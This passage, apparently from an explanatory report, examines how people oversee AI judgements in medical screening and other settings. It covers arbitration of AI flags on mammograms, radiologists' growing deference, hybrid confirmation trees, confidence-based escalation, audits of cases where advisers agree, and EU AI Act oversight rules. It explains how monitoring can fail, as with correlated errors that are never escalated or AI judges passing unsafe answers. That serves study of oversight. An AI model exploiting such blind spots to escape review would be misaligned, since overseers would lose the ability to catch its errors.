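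In 54% of dismissals, the Aberdeen arbitrators recorded that they saw no notable change since earlier images, and in another 30% that the marked area looked benign. Nearly two-thirds of the reviews took less than 30 seconds, and fewer than 1% of these led to a recall, compared with 31% of those that took two to five minutes. The arbitrators probably spent longer on cases that already looked suspicious, so we can't conclude from the times that haste caused dismissals. They had cleared four of the 11 women with cancer in ordinary arbitration before the AI's flag prompted a new review, so they were evidently willing to reverse an earlier decision. The three-year follow-up is not complete, so nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women they did not recall will turn out to have had cancer.

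In all these studies, the AI worked separately and other people then judged its flags. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, the AI instead sorted mammograms by risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read each, and showed those radiologists its findings as they read. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared this with ordinary double reading. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, enough to show that AI support was no worse, according to ReachMD's *AI-Supported Mammography Met Noninferiority For Interval Cancers* (2026). Radiologists who see the AI's findings sooner may be less likely to dismiss them, but are also exposed to its mistakes. In the simulated mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists often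 accepted wrong suggestions.

### Hiding whether the first reader was an AI

A direct way to look for bias is to show people the same kind of advice with and without naming its source. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues did this in Strasbourg for *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and an AI were the first readers. Four other radiologists then read every woman's images with the first reader's marks in view, and could accept the marks, dismiss them or add their own. The researchers randomised whether the marks came from the AI or a person, and whether the second reader knew which. All the marks were plain boxes, so their style did not reveal their source.

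Across human and AI first readers, second readers corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew who had made the marks and 13.6% when they didn't. In a separate comparison that adjusted for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI as when it was a human. Most of this advantage came from second readers dismissing the AI's false alarms.

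They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a human first reader had correctly marked. The second reader knew that the marks came from an AI in seven of these cases and didn't know in the other six. If distrust of AI had been the main cause, second readers should have dismissed far fewer cancers when they didn't know the marks came from an AI, though 13 cases are too few to be sure. Most of these cancers were small or subtle, with a median size of 11 millimetres, and in some cases the AI had also marked a harmless area. Second readers may have dismissed the cancers because they were hard to see.

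The researchers set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, which gave it a lower specificity and therefore more false alarms. Closer scrutiny did not make up for these extra false alarms. Final decisions were correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% when a person did.

These effects may be larger or smaller in ordinary screening. The second readers had no earlier images, and about four in ten of the women had cancer. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 study, radiologists flagged 34% of a set of mammograms during ordinary screening, but other radiologists flagged 59% of the same set when they read it in a collection where half the women had cancer. Readers who expect to find cancer may treat an AI's marks differently from readers who expect almost every woman to be healthy.

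### Learning or growing deference

The screening studies lasted months, so they reveal little about how radiologists' response to an AI changes with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows an American hospital system for five years after it introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, including the years before the AI was introduced. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area, but the radiologist makes the diagnosis.

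In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots that the AI reported. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in only 2% to 3% of the scans on which the AI reported none.

The fall could mean that radiologists learned from experience that the AI was usually right, or that they stopped checking, which would be overreliance. The rejection rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Suppose the AI reports 100 clots, 15 of the reports are wrong, and two groups of radiologists each reject 12 reports. If the first group rejects only wrong reports, it lets three errors through. If the second group rejects reports at random, it lets about 13 errors through and also dismisses about ten real clots.

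Several other findings bear on the question, but none settles it:

- *Diagnoses.* If radiologists had merely accepted more of the AI's reports, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot should have risen by almost two percentage points between the first year and the second. The average was nearly the same before the AI (10.1%) and after it (10.3%), which counts somewhat against growing deference. But the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, so a rise of two points could be hard to see.
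- *The most sceptical radiologists.* At the 95th percentile, rejection rates fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then climbed back to about 50% by the fifth. Some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then recovered their independence. The median radiologist, however, went from rejecting about 20% of reported clots to rejecting almost none.
- *Looking at the evidence.* The median radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's picture in only 32% of alerts. Those who did so in about a quarter of alerts agreed with the AI most often (91%), while those who did so least and those who did so most both agreed about 81% of the time. A radiologist can study the scan itself without touching the alert, so this is a weak measure of attention.
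- *Later scans.* Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the AI's report. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. The percentages imply only about 26 patients, and clots can form or dissolve within a month.

Death rates also stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether individual disputes ended correctly. The hospital could find out by having specialists re-read a sample of scans from the first and second years without seeing the AI's answers. If radiologists had learned, they would be rejecting fewer correct AI reports but about as many wrong ones. If they had become deferential, they would be rejecting fewer of both.

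The contrast with breast screening partly reflects how common the diseases are. About one in ten of the lung scans showed a clot, whereas most breast screening programmes find cancer in fewer than one in a hundred women. As with drug alerts, most alarms about the rarer disease are false, so a radiologist could habitually accept an AI's alarms about clots and dismiss those about breast cancer, and usually be right about both.

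### What arbitrators would need

An arbitrator needs to know how often the AI has been right in similar disputes. The AI's overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because it includes the easy cases on which everyone agreed. In Stockholm, the panel found cancer in 1.0% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, about twice the rate among all the women screened. The true rate could be higher, because the panel did not send most of the women flagged only by the AI for further tests.

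A record that separates types of finding would be even more useful. In Strasbourg, 92 of the 121 masses that the AI marked were cancers, but only 16 of the 121 clusters of tiny calcium deposits it marked were. Both proportions would be lower in ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer. But an arbitrator who knew of such a difference would have good reason to take the AI's marks on masses more seriously than its marks on calcium deposits.

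The record should also note whether a woman is attending for the first time. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI flagged 7.1% of these women and the first human reader flagged 11.8%, while the AI found slightly more cancers. The AI's opinion should count for more in these cases because the radiologist loses an advantage over it when there are no earlier images to compare. Among women who had been screened before, the AI found more cancers than the human readers but also raised more false alarms.

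Such a record can go out of date quickly. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran the AI on current mammograms at two NHS services, with thresholds based on data from 2016. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, two to three times as many as the first human readers did. They raised the thresholds after about two weeks, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. An arbitrator who judged the AI by its first fortnight would have been too harsh on it afterwards. Each change of threshold, software or X-ray machine is a reason to check the record again.

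Arbitrators also need to see exactly where the AI has marked a problem. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence score for each box the AI draws, naming the type of abnormality, and reducing the number of misplaced boxes. They also suggest designing the AI to use earlier images, which could remove many of the alarms arbitrators now dismiss because nothing has changed. Scores and outlines alone are unlikely to be enough, since the Stockholm panel had both and still recalled fewer than one in twenty of the women whom only the AI had flagged.

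Feedback is harder to provide, because a radiologist who dismisses a cancer may not find out for three years, if ever, whereas one who recalls a healthy woman usually learns about the false alarm after further tests. The screening service could record the position of every dismissed mark and the reason for dismissing it, then match these records with later diagnoses. Arbitrators should see a fair sample of all their dismissals. If they saw only the 93 cancers from the London study and none of the 2,307 correct dismissals, they would probably start recalling far too many women.

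A service could check its arbitrators for bias by repeating the Strasbourg test in everyday work. For a random sample of disputed mammograms, it could show all marks in the same style, without revealing whether a person or the AI made them. If arbitrators accepted more of the AI's marks when they didn't know the source, the service could use later diagnoses to check whether the extra recalls had found cancers or only added false alarms.

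## Sending only contested cases to a further human judge

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and other institutions have proposed the hybrid confirmation tree, a general form of the arbitration used in breast screening. A person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. At least one person has therefore approved every final answer, but most cases need only one person.

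### How the tree compares with ordinary AI advice

In the usual arrangement, an AI advises one person, who accepts or rejects its answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the tree using ten existing datasets containing about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The datasets included people's answers with and without AI advice, so the researchers could work out what the tree would have decided. They paired each unaided answer with the AI's and, where the two differed, used another participant's unaided answer to break the tie.

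The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 pooled), although in four the difference could be due to chance. The tree needed a tie-breaker in 20% to 49% of cases. It also won 11 of 16 comparisons in which the AI explained its advice. The three it lost all came from an experiment on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and a tie-breaker was little better than chance.

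The two arrangements differ only in how they settle disagreements:

| | One person advised by the AI | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer agrees with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejects it | 80% | 47% |

Berger and colleagues explain the results with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general willingness to accept advice. Let H be the share of correct advice that people accept after first disagreeing with it, and F the share of wrong advice they accept. Then

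discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad has discrimination of zero, and someone who leans toward rejecting advice has positive reluctance.

The researchers conclude that people with AI advice are too poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and also accept too little of its advice. Applying the formulas to the table's averages suggests that reluctance explains most of the gap. Advised people score about 0.43 for discrimination and 0.63 for reluctance, while tie-breakers score about 0.48 and −0.31. The tie-breakers were hardly better at discrimination, but they had no earlier answer of their own to defend. The comparison is rough because the averages cover very different tasks.

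Siding with the AI more often improved accuracy because the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. At the rates in the table, advised people would get 17 or 18 of those 34 right and tie-breakers about 21, but someone who always sided with the AI would also get 21 right. A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the procedure with a majority vote of three people on six datasets. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six. Where an AI clearly outperforms the available people, the argument for the tree is that a person should answer for the decision, even though this may sacrifice some accuracy.

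The tree was also about 12 points less accurate than advised people when the AI was wrong, though it was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. If people kept behaving the same way, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI was right less than about 53% of the time.

The tree's advantage over AI advice depends heavily on the tie-breaker's skill. In the five datasets that recorded the same people with and without advice, the researchers sorted participants into thirds by their unaided accuracy. With a tie-breaker from the best third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points when the first person came from the weakest third and by 5.6 points when the first person was also from the best. With a tie-breaker from the weakest third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice. An organisation with only a few experts should therefore have them break ties rather than give first opinions.

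### What the tie-breaker knows

The tie-breakers in these studies had answered the same question in the original experiment, without seeing the AI's answer or knowing that anyone had disagreed. This makes their opinions separate from the AI's, but real arbitrators seldom work this way. In the London breast screening study, arbitrators could see the AI's marks, and they dismissed most of the cases it had flagged in which cancer was diagnosed later.

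A tie-breaker would usually know that a case was contested, because only contested cases are sent to them. If they also saw the first person's answer to a yes-or-no question, they could work out the AI's. To prevent this, an organisation could hide both answers and mix contested cases with ordinary ones, but the tie-breaker would then lose useful information, such as where on a scan the AI had marked a problem. As a compromise, it could record the tie-breaker's answer before revealing the marks, then record a final answer. Comparing both answers with later results would show whether seeing the marks had helped.

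### How many cases to expect

Suppose two advisers are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Out of 1,000 cases, 180 go to the human judge, and ten wrong answers go unreviewed because both advisers gave them.

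If the correlation between their errors is r, then for every 1,000 cases

escalated cases = 180 × (1 − r)

unseen errors = 10 + 90 × r.

So each extra 0.1 of correlation removes 18 escalations and adds nine unseen errors. The last column below assumes that the tie-breaker is also right 90% of the time, including on contested cases.

| Correlation | Escalated cases | Unseen errors | Share of one adviser's errors that disagreement exposes | Final errors |
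|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 10 | 90% | 28 |
| 0.3 | 126 | 37 | 63% | 50 |
| 0.6 | 72 | 64 | 36% | 71 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100 |

With independent errors, the tree is right 97.2% of the time, much better than either adviser alone. With an error correlation of 0.6, it is right about 93% of the time. The tie-breaker can do little to improve this, because in 64 of the 71 remaining errors per 1,000 cases, the advisers agree on the wrong answer and the case is never sent on.

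A manager who sees only the number of escalations could easily misjudge how accurate the advisers are. Two independent advisers that were each right about 96% of the time would also disagree on 72 cases in 1,000, but they would both be wrong on only one or two. The same small number of escalations can therefore come from two excellent advisers or from two mediocre ones that make the same mistakes.

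### Disagreement rates in eye screening

Real disagreement rates can be far below 18%. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the procedure with 6,904 retinal photographs from a Seoul hospital. Three specialists had labelled each photograph separately, and an AI looked for diabetic retinopathy, age-related macular degeneration (which damages the centre of the retina) and retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein).

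| Condition | Images with the condition | Two specialists disagreed | A specialist and the AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 14.2% | 5.7–10.3% | 6.8–11.2% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 7.8% | 0.9–1.7% | 1.8–2.3% |
| Vein occlusion | 4.8% | 0.2–0.3% | 7.3% |

Replacing one of the first two specialists with the AI cut human readings per image from 2.00–2.10 to 1.02–1.11. Accuracy did not differ significantly for diabetic retinopathy or vein occlusion. For macular degeneration, three specialists had a sensitivity of 84.5%. With the AI, sensitivity was 84.2%, 91.6% or 95.0%, depending on which two specialists worked with it.

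The specialists almost never disagreed with each other about vein occlusion, but each disagreed with the AI on about 500 images, nearly all of them false alarms. The AI's maker had set its threshold to catch 99% of cases, and the AI wrongly flagged 492 images. The specialists' votes cleared at least 490 of these. A tie-breaker who saw mostly false alarms might stop looking closely, as doctors do with drug alerts.

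The AI's misses were harder to correct. It missed macular degeneration in 67 images, and the two specialists working with it corrected between 2 and 20 of those misses. They corrected 17 to 20 of its 37 misses of diabetic retinopathy. Two people must see the disease to overrule the AI, and if the first person also misses it, the second never reviews the image.

The researchers left out images that were too borderline for a senior ophthalmologist to label, which probably lowered the disagreement rates. The answer key came partly from the same three specialists' labels, which favours the all-human arrangement. Two of the four researchers work for the AI's maker.

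### Escalating when the AI is unsure

An organisation can also escalate a case when an adviser is unsure of its answer, which requires only one adviser. Language models often overstate their confidence, so the simplest rule, accepting any answer that the AI gives with at least 90% confidence, may accept wrong answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six downloadable models on eight datasets. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

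Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold from evidence instead. Their AI judges chose the better of two texts, and the aim was to match the choice that most people would make. The method has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred cases with known human answers. In their main tests they used 500.
2. Have the AI judge each case and record its confidence.
3. Start with a very high threshold. Count the AI's errors among the cases above it, and calculate the highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with that count.
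4. Lower the threshold in small steps, and stop before this upper limit exceeds the target.

The upper limit matters because results on a few hundred cases can look good by luck. Suppose the target is at most 10% errors and 100 labelled cases lie above the threshold. The threshold fails if the AI makes six errors, because an AI with a true error rate of 10% would make six or fewer about 12% of the time, which is more than the 10% risk of a false guarantee that Jung and colleagues allow. It passes with five errors, because the same AI would make five or fewer only about 6% of the time.

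The researchers measured a model's confidence by having it judge each case several times, each time with examples of a different person's judgements, and averaging the results. If a cheap model's confidence was low, the case went to a stronger one, and if the strongest model's confidence was also low, the system gave no verdict.

This guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that the AI's accepted verdicts will match people's at the target rate or better. In a test on summaries with a 90% agreement target, the system gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 repetitions. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence reached 90% covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of repetitions. These models are long out of date, but the method works with any model that gives a confidence score.

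Newer papers build on the same idea. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies a similar upper limit to a model's answers. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an unsure AI judge searches the web, then flags the case for human review if it is still unsure, though the researchers did not carry out that review.

The guarantee covers only the cases that the AI decides itself. If the AI decides 80% of cases with 95% accuracy and people decide the harder 20% with 70% accuracy, the whole system is right 90% of the time. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore assesses an escalation rule by the reliability of the AI and its human reviewers together. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) points out that sending every case to a person may be safe but isn't useful, so it first finds the thresholds that meet the safety target and then picks the most useful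 of them.

Some targets require a lot of escalation whatever the method. If an AI is wrong on a share μ of cases and the target is α, Kotte shows that the system must hold back at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. For an AI that is wrong 24% of the time and a target of 10%, this is 15.6%. Out of 1,000 cases, even a perfect confidence score would have to hold back 156 of the 240 wrong answers, leaving 84 errors among 844 accepted answers. Real scores also hold back many right answers, so the workload will be larger. An organisation can do this calculation before it builds anything.

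### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones, though small differences may be harmless. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds on texts by one group of chatbots and tested them on texts by others, the system still met its target more than 90% of the time. But when Kotte moved thresholds to a different dataset on which the AI's error rate exceeded the target, the system missed the target in 14 of 16 tests. A method that adjusted the threshold as results came in missed the target just as often, though it helped when conditions changed gradually. A monitor that received the correct answer to every case gave no false assurance in any of the 16 tests.

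*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each known type of case, monitors incoming cases for changes and uses a cautious threshold for unfamiliar ones. Separate thresholds also address the problem that a guarantee about the average error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If 5% of patients belong to a group for which the AI is wrong 40% of the time, those errors add only two percentage points to the overall rate.

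A threshold, like a track record, needs updating with newly labelled cases when the model or the kind of case changes. The organisation should also check the threshold between updates, because the cases may change without warning.

It makes sense to escalate a case when the advisers disagree or when either of them is unsure, because the two rules catch different errors. Low confidence can flag a wrong answer that both advisers give, and disagreement can flag a wrong answer that one adviser gives too confidently. Neither rule catches a wrong answer that both advisers give confidently.

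### Checking the cases on which everyone agreed

Someone also has to check a random sample of the cases where the advisers agree, because a judge who only breaks ties never sees them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI judges that grade medical text, since an AI judge cannot refer failures it doesn't recognise. The paper cites an evaluation of an AI system for paediatricians in which AI judges, asked to pass or fail each answer, passed 89% to 100% of those that doctors had rated unsafe. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the doctors. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) follows the same principle in an audit by two language models. The audit queues their disagreements for human review and doesn't close a case just because they agree.

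In the example of the two advisers who are each right 90% of the time, auditing a sample of 100 agreed cases could distinguish independent errors from correlated ones, which the number of escalations alone cannot do. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 820 of 1,000 cases and be wrong on ten of them, so the sample would contain about one error and have a 27% chance of containing none. If the correlation were 0.6, they would agree on 928 cases and be wrong on 64 of them, so the sample would contain about seven errors. The audit would also take less work than judging the 108 escalations that the correlation had removed.

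Smaller samples are much less informative. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports no disagreement in a recheck of 40 decisions. The true rate of disagreement could still have been about 7%, and another AI model, not a person, did the rechecking.

The auditor should not know what the advisers decided. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this because wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists. The organisation could put agreed and contested cases into one queue without marking which is which, and have the same expert break the ties and audit the agreed cases.

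An auditor who is right 90% of the time would wrongly dispute about ten of the 100 sampled cases, whereas only one real error would be expected if the advisers' errors were independent. The organisation should therefore confirm each apparent error with a second expert or, better, with evidence the advisers did not have, such as a later test result.

An organisation can also check the agreed cases most likely to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models had both accepted and ranked them using the confidence of probes that read the models' internal activity. The best version of this score ranked a shared error as more suspicious than a correct agreement 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on known shared errors reached 82%, but fell to 64–66% on unfamiliar datasets. Such a ranking could help reviewers find more errors per hour, but the organisation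 still needs a random sample to estimate how many errors remain.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in biometric identification and migration control, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's summary on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and oversight measures should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an AI's output automatically or too much. The trial with trained doctors in Lahore showed that awareness alone is a weak protection.

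The law is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Under the text in *Article 14 Human Oversight*, the organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial commentary, reads "separately" as requiring two independent checks, so a second signature on the first person's decision is not enough. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although these are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

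The hybrid confirmation tree would not satisfy this rule. If the AI reports a match and the first person agrees, the tree accepts the match after one human check, whereas the law requires two. The law's procedure also guards only against false matches. Suppose each person confirms 90% of true matches and 10% of false ones. If their errors are independent, both confirm 81% of the true matches and 1% of the false ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both are looking at the same blurred photograph, they confirm 5.5% of the false ones. So it matters that the two people work separately, preferably with more than one image.

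None of these requirements applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new schedule covers the Act's sections on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the date for uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety laws, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists 2 August 2028.
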